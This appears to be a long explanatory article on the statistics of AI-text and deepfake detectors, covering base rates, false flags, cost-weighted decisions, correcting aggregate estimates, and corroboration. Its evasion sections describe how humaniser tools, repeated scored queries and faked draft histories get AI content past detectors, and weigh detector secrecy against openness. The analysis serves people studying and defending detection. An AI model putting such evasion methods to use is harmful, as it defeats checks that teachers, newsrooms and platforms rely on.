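*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram's detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. The rate was higher at small local papers and in topics such as weather. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. The base rate is therefore much higher for a guest column than for a news report in the same paper. Requarth, in *The Problem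 with AI Detector Companies*, notes that four of the study's authors worked for Pangram, which benefits when AI writing looks common and its detector looks able to find it.

Estimates for social media depend on which posts the researchers looked at. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. They defined deepfakes as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. They found deepfakes in 43 (11%) of 400 posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and in 32 of 100 posts found by searching for AI terms. Both shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation. Neither share applies to a whole platform.

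Rates also vary widely within one platform. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-software company Kapwing, counted 59% of the first 500 videos that TikTok served to a new account as "AI slop." Kapwing also sampled popular tags, and the trade publication Net Influencer reports that the rate was only 1.3% for fashion and 1.6% for fitness. The imaginary detector's flags would be right 99% of the time in the new account's feed but only 54% among the fashion videos.

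A journalist often starts with a post that is misleading in some way. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers examined widely seen posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). AI-generated content accounted for 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Science Feedback's companion article, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, gives 7% for Facebook, 4.4% for X and 2.6% for Instagram. Since most misleading posts contained no AI images or video, a newsroom shouldn't assume a base rate of 50% just because a clip's caption is false. At Instagram's rate, about 71% of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct.

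Most of these estimates are well above the 0.1% and 1% in the table. The warning that most flags will be false was stronger when AI-made content was rare, and it still holds for narrow searches and for categories where people make nearly everything. On a typical feed or university course, a detector as good as the imaginary one would now produce flags that are right much more often than wrong. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the reader does with the flag.

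### The cost of a wrong action

Let p be the chance that a flag is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and M the cost of doing nothing about a right one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·L, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p·M. Acting is cheaper when

p > L / (L + M)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they don't need a unit. If a teacher thinks that punishing an honest student is 20 times as bad as letting an AI-written essay pass, p must exceed 20/21, or 95.2%, to justify a punishment. The 90.9% flag from the table falls short. If an analyst thinks that missing a fraud campaign is 20 times as bad as wasting time on an innocent account, p only has to exceed 1/21, or 4.8%, so a flag with an 8.3% chance of being right is worth checking. The analyst can act on a weaker flag than the teacher can because opening a file does much less harm than punishing a student.

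The same reader may also need different levels of certainty for different actions. The cost ratios here are illustrative too.

| Reader and action | Chance that the flag is right | L to M | Chance needed | Is the flag enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst opens a file | 8.3% | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | Yes |
| Analyst suspends the account | 8.3% | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | No |
| Member of the public names the writer online | 47.6% | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | No |
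| Teacher asks the student about the essay | 90.9% | 1 to 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Teacher punishes the student | 90.9% | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | No |
| Journalist holds the story to trace the clip | 98.9% | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | Yes |
| Journalist reports that the clip is fake | 98.9% | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | No |

The journalist's decision to hold the story doesn't depend on the detector. An unflagged clip still has a 9.2% chance of being AI-made, which is also above 4.8%, so the newsroom should trace the clip whatever the result. A detector is useful for a decision only if a flag and a clean result would lead to different actions.

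The rule assumes that the person deciding counts the whole of L. A teacher who punishes the wrong student may have to defend the decision at an appeal, and a newspaper may have to print a correction. Someone who posts a screenshot accusing a stranger usually faces almost no consequences if the flag is wrong, so their own L may be close to zero and nearly any flag will seem good enough to post.

The answer can also change with small differences in the figures. With the imaginary detector, a teacher who needs a predictive value of 95.2% reaches it once the base rate is above 18.2%. Turnitin's share for American higher education, 19.4%, would give 95.6%, just enough to punish, while the British share would give 90.7%. This still doesn't justify punishing American students on a flag alone. If the false-positive rate for a particular assignment is 2% instead of 1%, the 95.6% falls to 91.5%. And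 for a punishment, a flag is right only if the student broke a rule. If one in 20 of the AI-written essays came from students who had permission, only 90.8% of flags would be right, even with a false-positive rate of 1%.

### One writer, many checks

A teacher sees one essay at a time, but a student hands in many. If a student writes 40 honest essays during a degree and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate checks all of them, the chance of at least one flag is

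1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

This calculation assumes that errors on different essays are independent. It also applies to a class of 40 honest students who hand in one essay each. A university that checks everything will therefore wrongly flag a large minority of its honest students at some point. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) points out that even error rates below 1% produce a substantial number of wrongful flags across millions of submissions. If people wrote 80% of the 33 million American submissions in Turnitin's data, a 1% rate would mean 264,000 false flags in seven months.

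Detector errors on the same writer's essays are probably not independent, because people keep their writing habits. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) treats each student as having their own false-positive rate, which depends on style, ability, subject and first language. Suppose that nine students in ten have a rate of 0.5% and the tenth has a rate of 5.5%. The average is still 1%, but over 40 essays the share of honest students with at least one flag is 25%, compared with 33% if every student had a 1% rate. The risk of at least one flag is 18% for most students and 90% for the other tenth.

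A second flag is then poor evidence against a student. A misconduct committee might take it as confirmation, because if each honest essay had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, only 6% of honest students would get two or more flags in 40 essays. In the unlucky group, 65% would. The same writing style may have set off the same detector again.

Garland also derives a lower limit on false flags. If a share of students write so much like AI that the total variation distance between their work and AI text is at most δ, then

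average false-positive rate ≥ share × (sensitivity − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI work, so it must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays on average. Garland presents these inputs as illustrative, since nobody has measured them. By the same formula, a detector with 90% sensitivity and an average false-positive rate of 1% is possible only if no more than about 1.2% of students are that close to AI text. The low false-positive rates that commercial detectors achieved on old admissions essays therefore suggest that, for that kind of writing, such students are much rarer than one in ten. Despite its 1% average, the hypothetical detector would flag at least 85% of the honest work of any students who are that close.

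If a teacher runs an honest essay through five detectors, each with an independent 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one flags it is 4.9%. Trying detectors until one flags the essay therefore raises the false-positive rate almost fivefold. Requiring flags from two detectors lowers it. If their errors are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 90 again, raising the teacher's 90.9% to 99.9%.

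Whether detectors' errors are independent depends on the texts. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two different kinds of detector on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But on the TOEFL essays from 2023, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, when independent errors at their average false-positive rate would have produced at most three such essays. Visokay and colleagues suspect that website templates caused many of the false flags in their study, and two detectors may react to different templates. A student's plain, predictable English can mislead several detectors at once, so agreement between them is weaker evidence about an essay than the web-page result suggests.

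### When people post only the flags

Suppose 1,000 people each check one news article with the imaginary detector, and AI wrote ten of the articles. The detector flags nine of those and about ten written by people. If everyone who gets a flag posts a screenshot, their followers see 19 accusations, about half of them false. They don't see the 981 checks that produced no flag, so AI writing seems common and the detector seems never to clear anyone.

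One determined critic can produce the same bias. If the detector has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 columns that a columnist wrote without AI. The critic can then post a flagged column and leave out the rest. The 1% rate applies to an article chosen in advance, not to one chosen because the detector flagged it. Anyone who posts a flag should also say how many articles they checked and with how many tools, because readers can't judge the flag without those numbers.

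Requarth reports that Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, has used his company's detector to accuse individual journalists by name on X. Pangram's false-positive rate is very low in independent tests, so its flags are much stronger evidence than the imaginary detector's. But Spero has a commercial reason to publicise flags, and his followers would still need to know how many articles were checked to judge the risk of a mistake.

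Many people run well-known work through detectors. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues report that the author denies using AI and that nobody had reached a firm conclusion at the time of writing. People who check a winning story and get a clean result have nothing to report, so the flagged winners that reach the news are a selected group. The flag may still be right, but with so many checks, the detector's false-positive rate understates how often an honest winner will be reported as flagged.

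### Correcting a total

False flags do less damage when the question is how much of a collection is AI-made, because a researcher can subtract them without knowing which items they are. The flagged share, q, combines correct and false flags:

q = s·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a platform runs the imaginary detector on 100,000 posts and it flags 1,089, or 1.09%. The corrected base rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%, so the raw share is nearly eleven times the corrected rate. If the detector flags 9.9% of the posts instead, the corrected rate is 10%, almost the same as the raw share.

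The correction doesn't make the flags reliable for individual items. At a base rate of 10%, a researcher can be fairly confident that 10,000 of 100,000 items are AI-made, but still can't tell which 900 of the 9,900 flagged items are human-made. This is why Mantzarlis prefers to use detectors on large collections. He told the Reuters Institute that a publication or a university could use overall shares to develop policies and teaching on AI use. He also sees a conflict with how the companies make money, because they rely on large institutions that pay to use the tools for important decisions, which he calls "the worst use case". A university that buys a detector to enforce its rules will want to know whose work was flagged, although large institutions could in principle ask only for totals.

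Estimating how much text is AI-generated requires accurate error rates, and those from a benchmark may not apply to other text. Visokay and colleagues took 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and set the threshold of Pangram's open detector to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts. On real pages from before 2022, when AI text was very rare, the detector flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. If it flags 35% of such bilingual pages today and its sensitivity is 72.5%, the formula gives a base rate of 48% using the benchmark's 1% false-positive rate, but 15% using the 28.5% measured on real pages.

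To avoid this mistake, the researchers estimated error rates separately for different languages, text lengths and types of website, using the old pages as a control. Their model also allows these rates to change over time and includes the remaining uncertainty in the result. They estimate that about 24% of web pages with enough text to check contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%.

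In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector and archive for the Pew Research Center. The detector flagged only 10% of English pages from July 2026. Many of these pages were old, and among the few dated after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%. Pew puts the flagged share before ChatGPT at around 1% and considers those flags mostly false positives. Correcting the 10% for that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5% gives 12.6%, still far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found a month later.

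Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of old English-language pages in the Pew study and 4.5% in the other, so Pew's setting seems to have been stricter and probably missed more AI text. To match an estimate of 32.8%, the detector's sensitivity in the Pew study would have to be only about 28%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with very little text. Even for the English-language web, with hundreds of thousands of pages checked, the base rate could be anywhere from an eighth to a third.

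### When nobody knows the base rate

This arithmetic depends on the base rate in a particular class, which nobody knows. Turnitin's national shares are a poor guide to one seminar, where students may know the teacher well, write about their own experience or have permission to use AI. Ignoring base rates doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who treats a flag from the imaginary detector as 99% certain has in effect assumed a base rate of at least 52%.

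A teacher can instead ask how high the base rate would need to be to justify punishment. With the imaginary detector and the cost ratios above, it would need to be over 18.2%, while an analyst could justify opening a file if only about one item in 1,800 were AI-made. Most analysts can be confident that their base rate is higher than that, even if they don't know it exactly. A teacher can't assume the base rate is over 18.2%, so not knowing it is a reason not to punish on a flag.

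A large institution can also use its own flags to calculate an upper limit on the share that are false. That share is at most the detector's false-positive rate divided by the share of all items it flags. If a university's detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and flags 10% of essays, no more than about one flag in ten is false on average, whatever the base rate. The audit by Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram had a false-positive rate of 0.08% on news articles. At that rate, fewer than one flag in 100 in the newspaper study would be false, provided that the rate holds for local weather reports and opinion columns. The method doesn't help a teacher with 30 students. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one flag even if all 30 are honest, so the teacher can learn almost nothing from a single flag about how common AI use is in the class.

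A teacher's suspicion also changes the starting probability, but by less than many teachers may expect. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. GPTZero classified as AI 67.8% of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI than human, so the officers' suspicion roughly doubled the odds. In a class with a base rate of 10%, equally accurate suspicion would raise the probability for the suspected essay to 19%, and a flag from the imaginary detector would then raise it to 95.5%. That is just above the 95.2% needed to punish, but the calculation assumes that the teacher and the detector make their mistakes on different essays, and a student whose natural prose is very orderly could mislead both.

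In the admissions study, 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones had at least one flagged essay. If those were the base rates for single essays, the imaginary detector's flags would be right 99.5% of the time for international applicants and 98.3% for domestic ones. An office that treated flags differently by nationality would gain very little accuracy, and it would hold honest international applicants responsible for what other applicants did.

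Even a precisely known base rate can't justify a punishment by itself. If 96% of a class had broken the rules, the cost rule, at a ratio of 20 to 1, would recommend punishing every student. Even students whose essays the detector had cleared would be included, unless their results lowered the chance of guilt enough. One student in 25 would be innocent, and the case against them would consist entirely of what their classmates had done. A flag adds information about the essay, but when the base rate is high, most of the certainty behind a 98% or 99% chance of guilt comes from other people's behaviour. A student can't rebut that part of the case, though they can answer questions about their own drafts and arguments.

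## Evasion and what open access reveals

The figures for the four readers apply only if nobody tries to get past the detector. But people who want AI-made work to pass as human can alter it. This lowers the detector's sensitivity but doesn't change how often it flags honest work. Clean results become less reassuring, and the remaining flags are more likely to be wrong.

### How evasion weakens a flag

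In the teacher's class, where AI wrote 10% of the essays, 90.9% of the imaginary detector's flags are right. Suppose evasion cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 30%. Among 1,000 essays, it then flags 30 of the 100 AI essays and still flags 9 of the 900 honest ones, so only 76.9% of its flags are right. An honest student is no more likely to be flagged than before, but honest students now make up 23% of the flagged group, up from 9%, because the detector catches fewer AI users.

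The table repeats the calculation for all four readers, with the same base rates as before and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Reader | Base rate | Flags that are right: 90% sensitivity | Flags that are right: 30% sensitivity | Unflagged items that are AI-made: 90% sensitivity | Unflagged items that are AI-made: 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.1% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
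| Member of the public | 1% | 47.6% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Teacher | 10% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Journalist | 50% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 9.2% | 41.4% |

The journalist's flags are usually correct because half of the clips are AI-made, but clean results are less reliable. A clip that passes the weakened detector still has a 41% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% before the check, so the newsroom learns very little from a clean result.

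Evasion can also change what a reader should do. With the cost ratios used earlier, an analyst needs a 4.8% chance that a flag is right to justify opening a file, but with evasion the chance is only 2.9%. The base rate would have to be above about one item in 600, up from one in 1,800. A teacher who wanted to punish students on a flag alone would need a base rate above 40%, up from 18.2%. Asking a student about a flagged essay is still reasonable, because the flag has a 76.9% chance of being right.

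### Two detectors and 642 abstracts

Several companies sell "humanisers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, presented in August 2026, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues measured how one such tool affected Pangram and GPTZero. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to produce three AI versions of each: one polished without further context, one polished with the full article as context, and one newly written from the article.

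| Abstracts from | Detector | Originals flagged | AI versions missed | AI versions missed after humanising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0.0% | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 0.0% | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram | 14.9% | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 8.9% | 38.4% | 96.1% |

Before humanising, most of the abstracts that the detectors missed were polished ones. Pangram missed under 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, and GPTZero missed about 15%. After humanising, both detectors missed nearly everything. If the imaginary detector caught only 4% of the AI essays in the teacher's class, it would flag 4 AI essays and 9 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The flags on recent originals can't show how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, because some of the researchers may have used AI.

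Karr and colleagues also tested a small general-purpose language model, GPT-5 Nano, as a detector of AI text. It still flagged about 70% of the humanised versions of the older abstracts, but it also flagged 47% of the human originals from those years. A flag from it therefore multiplies the odds that an abstract is AI-written by only about 1.5, which makes its resistance to evasion of little use.

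The comparison between polishing and evasion is more troubling for schools. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones when Gemini had only polished them. It flagged under 4% of all AI versions after they were humanised. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing with AI now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. However, they told Gemini to do more than correct grammar, and whether such polishing is honest depends on the rules of the course. Even so, an author who openly polishes a text is clearly easier to catch than one who disguises a fully generated text, which is the reverse of what most misconduct rules intend.

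The study covers abstracts rather than student essays, and it tests only one humaniser. Other humanisers can produce very different results. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) examined 33 AI texts that 11 commercial humanisers had each rewritten. Seven commercial detectors had scored every rewrite for how likely it was to be human-written. The average score ranged from 0.13 for one humaniser to 0.96 for another, so some humanisers barely work. Pangram also withstood the humaniser in the audit by Jabarian and Imas, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI text in most genres. A vendor that claims its detector resists humanisers therefore needs to name the humanisers tested and the date of the test.

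Humanising can also damage a text. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived. Depending on the tool, at least one was changed or dropped in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases rather than anyone's speech. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. These estimates are rough, since only 20 documents per tool contained such details. A wrong figure or an altered quotation doesn't show that AI wrote an essay, since people make these mistakes too, but a teacher can ask about it or mark it down without establishing who wrote the sentence.

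Detectors for images and video can also be evaded. *Fit for Purpose?* tested detectors from universities, governments and companies on political deepfakes that had circulated online. Paid tools did better than free ones, but simple manipulations could mislead all of them, especially in video. A freelance journalist who relies on a free tool has particular reason to distrust a finding that an image or video is real.

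### Tests designed to be hard

Detectors miss the most AI text when people deliberately try to fool them. Mantzarlis describes one such attempt in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. He experimented with Pangram to find kinds of AI text that it tended to misclassify, then assembled 588 samples that exploited those weaknesses. Pangram labelled 86% of them as human. He tested 2,154 samples in all and was "relatively impressed" by how well the tool resisted attack.

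Mantzarlis chose the samples for their chance of evading Pangram, so the 86% doesn't estimate how much AI text Pangram misses in everyday use. Suppose one AI text in 100 shared the features he exploited, and Pangram missed 86% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate would be just under 2%.

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI compared how Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai performed on easy and hard tests. Each detector missed 1% or less of 297 passages that language models had written from short, plain requests. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of another 297 passages, in which the models imitated particular authors. These figures are averages across genres, and Pangram missed 1% of the imitations in one genre and 25% in another.

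Readers need different miss rates depending on whom they are trying to catch. A teacher whose students mostly paste in chatbot output should look at the plain test, while an analyst tracking a fraud network should look at the hard one, because the network will keep using whatever gets through. A hard test also shows what a detector's maker needs to fix. If the maker corrects the weaknesses Mantzarlis found, its next release could make his 86% figure out of date.

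### The detection dilemma

To test content against a detector, people need some access to it or to its results. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that this creates a conflict between usefulness and security, because a detector becomes easier to defeat as more people can use it. They developed the argument in workshops with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, machine-learning research and human rights work. They wrote about synthetic images, audio and video and the technology of late 2020, but the reasoning applies equally to text.

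They distinguish five levels of exposure. A published trained model is the most exposed, because anyone can download it, study it and test content against it in private. Developers can also use it to train a new generator that defeats it. With open queries, the model stays secret, but anyone can submit a nearly unlimited number of items and see the results. Public detection websites work this way. A platform that immediately labels every upload its detector flags is in effect open to queries too, because uploaders can see the result each time.

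Publishing a detector's design without the trained model exposes less than open queries do. Outsiders learn how the detector works but can't test anything until they train their own copy. That takes expertise, data and computing power, and the copy will make somewhat different mistakes. A controlled service reveals even less, because the operator vets its users and can limit how many items they check. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government's propaganda team steals a reporter's password and checks a planned campaign against a restricted detector. The operator notices the jump in traffic and locks the account, but could not have cut off access to a published model in this way.

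The lowest level is private use, in which one organisation keeps the detector secret and never lets outsiders infer its results. But secrecy can't make a poor detector accurate. Leibowicz and colleagues cite Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, in which one leading entry was right about 83% of the time on videos Facebook had produced for the contest, but only about 57% of the time on videos from real users, even though nobody had made the users' videos to fool a detector.

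Open queries are dangerous because an evader can keep trying and use only the version that passes. If each version has an independent chance m of passing, then

chance that at least one of n versions passes = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

and the evader needs 1/m attempts on average. For the imaginary detector, which misses 10% of AI-made items, that is ten attempts. Leibowicz and colleagues give the example of a detector that is 99.9% accurate, which would take about 1,000. With a limit of five attempts, the evader would succeed 41% of the time against the imaginary detector but only 0.5% of the time against the better one. A limit therefore protects a good detector much more than a mediocre one.

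Versions of the same item resemble one another, so real attempts are not independent, and some items will need many more attempts to pass than the formula suggests. But a numerical score makes evasion easier, because it shows whether a change brought the item closer to passing even when the detector still flags it. This is why *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, recommends limiting queries and hiding confidence scores even from trusted partners.

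### What people reveal by acting on a result

An adversary with no access to a detector can still learn from what its users do. Leibowicz and colleagues rank these signals by strength. The strongest is immediate action by a platform, such as removing, labelling or demoting an item. Delayed action on a specific item is still a strong signal, as is publicly calling the item fake or using it as evidence against whoever made it. A delayed response to an account or group is a weak signal if it doesn't identify the item responsible, and aggregate statistics give no signal.

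Explaining a detector's decision shows adversaries more than the decision alone does, since those who know which tool or artifact gave an item away know what to change. But people have less reason to trust an accusation without an explanation.

Leibowicz and colleagues also write that every use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future. Their own ranking suggests an exception, since an adversary learns nothing from a use whose consequences no outsider can observe. The estimate of AI text on the web by Visokay and colleagues is close to this case. They report shares of web pages and state that they do not intend any detector's output as conclusive evidence of authorship. They also plan to release the sampled pages with their individual scores. If the detector were secret, this would give adversaries the answers to thousands of queries, which the shares alone would not. Here the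 release reveals little, because the detector is open and anyone can already run it.

The four readers reveal very different amounts to an adversary. An analyst who uses a private detector to choose which accounts to investigate reveals almost nothing. If the platform uses the same detector to remove uploads automatically, an adversary can test uploads and see the results at once while hiding among millions of ordinary users. Waiting and then suspending a whole network makes it harder to tell which item triggered the decision, but harmful content stays up in the meantime. Delay makes sense against a long-running fraud campaign, but it wouldn't stop one of the paper's fictional adversaries, a teenager who fakes videos of schoolmates and only needs them to stay up for a few hours.

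A journalist who delays a story to trace a clip also reveals little, because outsiders rarely learn why a story didn't appear. Reporting that the clip is fake reveals much more, and naming the detector that flagged it makes that information more useful to an adversary. If the newsroom instead shows that the clip was assembled from older footage, it can explain this fully to readers without revealing anything about its detector. This explanation is also better because readers can compare the clip with the older footage themselves.

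A student whose instructor shares a Turnitin report learns how the detector judged one essay, but only after handing it in and coming under suspicion. That is a risky way to test a detector, although a class that compares reports could learn somewhat more. Withholding the report from an accused student would therefore protect the detector very little and make it much harder for the student to respond.

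Giving the public access to a detector creates the most exposure, even if they never act on a result. Leibowicz and colleagues ranked settings by exposure, with journalists' investigations near the low end, platform-wide scanning near the high end and tools for the general public at the top. People who want to evade a detector can use a public website too, and the operator can't easily tell a curious reader from someone testing a fake. A screenshot that accuses a writer may do the writer great harm, but an adversary can learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the website.

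### Does secrecy work?

*Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) describes a market that gets around restrictions on access to detectors. The case for restricting access assumes that the restrictions work. Moorhouse and Jia, who both teach at the City University of Hong Kong, found sellers on popular e-commerce sites who, for a few dollars, offer students a score from the detector their university uses, although its maker sells it only to institutions. Some students buy several reports and revise their essay until the score looks safe. Moorhouse and Jia couldn't establish how the sellers get access or how large the market is, but prices rise when final essays are due.

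The restriction still has some effect. Each check costs money, and some buyers complain that the seller's check stored their draft, which led to a plagiarism accusation when they submitted the essay. But students willing to pay an illicit seller can see their scores, while students who obey the rules can't. Moorhouse and Jia also report that students now treat revision mainly as a way to lower the score, at the expense of their arguments and evidence.

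The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan their work in advance, because detectors sometimes flag legitimate writing. Checking in advance can change a flag's predictive value. Suppose half of the AI users in the teacher's class check their essays and revise them until the imaginary detector passes them. Its sensitivity falls to 45%, and its predictive value falls from 90.9% to 83.3%. If half of the honest students do the same, false flags also fall by half and the predictive value returns to 90.9%. The detector still misses more than half of the AI essays, and honest students who can't afford the checks bear all the remaining risk of a false flag.

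The same article describes products that fake signs of gradual drafting in a document's history. Evasion can therefore weaken both the flag and some of the evidence a teacher would use to check it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out how good a detector is. *The Verification Crisis (2026)*, a study of expert opinion on AI disinformation, notes that commercial detectors are often "black boxes" with unpublished accuracy on new data. Turnitin says it tests its model before each update on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT to keep false positives under 1%, and accepts more misses as a result. Outsiders can't repeat that test. In *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*, Luckhurst quotes Turnitin's objection that an outside study of its scores used a small set of artificially mixed documents, so results could differ for real submissions. The objection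 is fair, but only Turnitin and its customers have large numbers of real submissions with scores.

Even detectors that accept public queries are only partly open to testing. Pangram invites researchers to apply for free credits if they promise to publish their results. This helps independent work, but the company chooses who receives the credits. Epoch AI's subscription to Originality.ai did not allow automated queries, so it had to run its tests through the website. Epoch AI also warns that companies can update their detectors without notice, so a published error rate may describe a version that no longer exists. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that too much secrecy does harm, because fewer people would work on detection and most defenders would never get the best tools. They recommend a middle course, which they call "goldilocks exposure".

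How much this matters depends on how many people try to evade detection, and many apparently don't. Nearly a fifth of the American university work in Turnitin's data scored above 80%, and few of those students can have hidden their AI use. In the British survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, 17% of undergraduates said they had generated text with AI for assessed work and edited it with a digital tool. Students weren't asked why, and such tools include ordinary grammar checkers, so the share trying to evade a detector is probably smaller. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* quotes other researchers in Britain, who concluded that most students who use AI are honest most of the time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who evade detectors have a reason not to admit it.

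The fall in sensitivity from 90% to 30% is therefore a severe case for a classroom. If the imaginary detector caught 4% of humanised essays and 90% of other AI essays, its sensitivity would fall to 30% only if about 70% of the students who submit AI text used a humaniser. If a quarter of them did, its sensitivity would be 68.5%, and 88.4% of the teacher's flags would still be right. An analyst can't assume that only a quarter of fraudsters will try to evade detection, because a fraud network loses its accounts when it is caught and can spread the cost of evasion over thousands of posts.

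## Checking a score and relying on it

Corroboration is evidence about an item's origin that does not come from the detector, such as a student's drafts or a witness's account of a filmed event. It can settle a case that a flag leaves open, but some readers can get much more of it than others. Some who could get it never look because they already believe the score.

### What a second piece of evidence adds

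The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to AI. It is the probability of finding the evidence if AI made the item, divided by the probability of finding it if a person did:

likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence | AI made the item) / Pr(evidence | a person made the item)

A flag from the imaginary detector has a ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90, which is why it multiplied the odds by 90 in the earlier examples. A clean result has a ratio of 0.10/0.99, so it divides the odds by about ten. Evidence that is equally common in human and AI work has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, even if it looks suspicious.

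A reader with two pieces of evidence can multiply the odds by both ratios:

odds after both = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

This works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent for items of the same origin. Among human-made items, those the detector flags must be no more likely than the rest to show the second kind of evidence, and the same must hold among AI-made items. Otherwise the reader has to calculate the second ratio from flagged items alone.

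Suppose the teacher asks the student who wrote a flagged essay for its version history. With a base rate of 10%, the flag has raised the odds that AI wrote the essay to 10 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of honest students can produce a convincing history and 10% of AI users can fake one. A convincing history then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth, and lowers the probability that AI wrote the essay from 90.9% to 56%. Failure to produce one has a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the probability to 97.8%, which exceeds the 95.2% needed to justify punishment under the cost ratio used earlier.

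The result depends on how many honest students keep drafts. If only half of them do, a missing history has a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the probability reaches only 94.7%. A missing history is therefore serious evidence only where nearly every honest student keeps drafts, for instance because the course told students at the start to write in a document that records changes.

### Detectors that share mistakes

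The quickest check is to run the item through another detector. If two detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.01% of human-made items, or one in 10,000. If the second repeats half of the first's mistakes, both will flag 0.5%, fifty times as many. If the second also catches 90% of the AI-made items that the first catches, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. That raises the teacher's probability that the item is AI-made from 90.9% to 94.7%, compared with 99.9% if the errors were independent. The second flag is then no stronger evidence than missing drafts in a class where half of the honest students keep none.

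Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested how far to trust image detectors when they agree. Ali compares such agreement to corroboration in Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source to support every crucial fact. Ali ran three open classifiers on 2,000 images from X made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

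| What counts as a flag | AI images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 85.0% | 16.8% | 5 |
| Classifier B | 79.1% | 5.5% | 14 |
| Classifier C | 7.5% | 0.05% | 150, from a single false flag |
| At least one of the three | 95.7% | 20.7% | 5 |
| At least two of the three | 69.5% | 1.7% | 42 |
| All three | 6.5% | 0.0% | no false flags to calculate from |

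Requiring two flags made the result much stronger evidence than a flag from A or B alone, but it also meant missing more AI images. The classifiers made some of the same mistakes, and 33 of the real photographs got flags from at least two of them. If their errors had been independent, about 19 would have, and the likelihood ratio would have been about 74 instead of 42.

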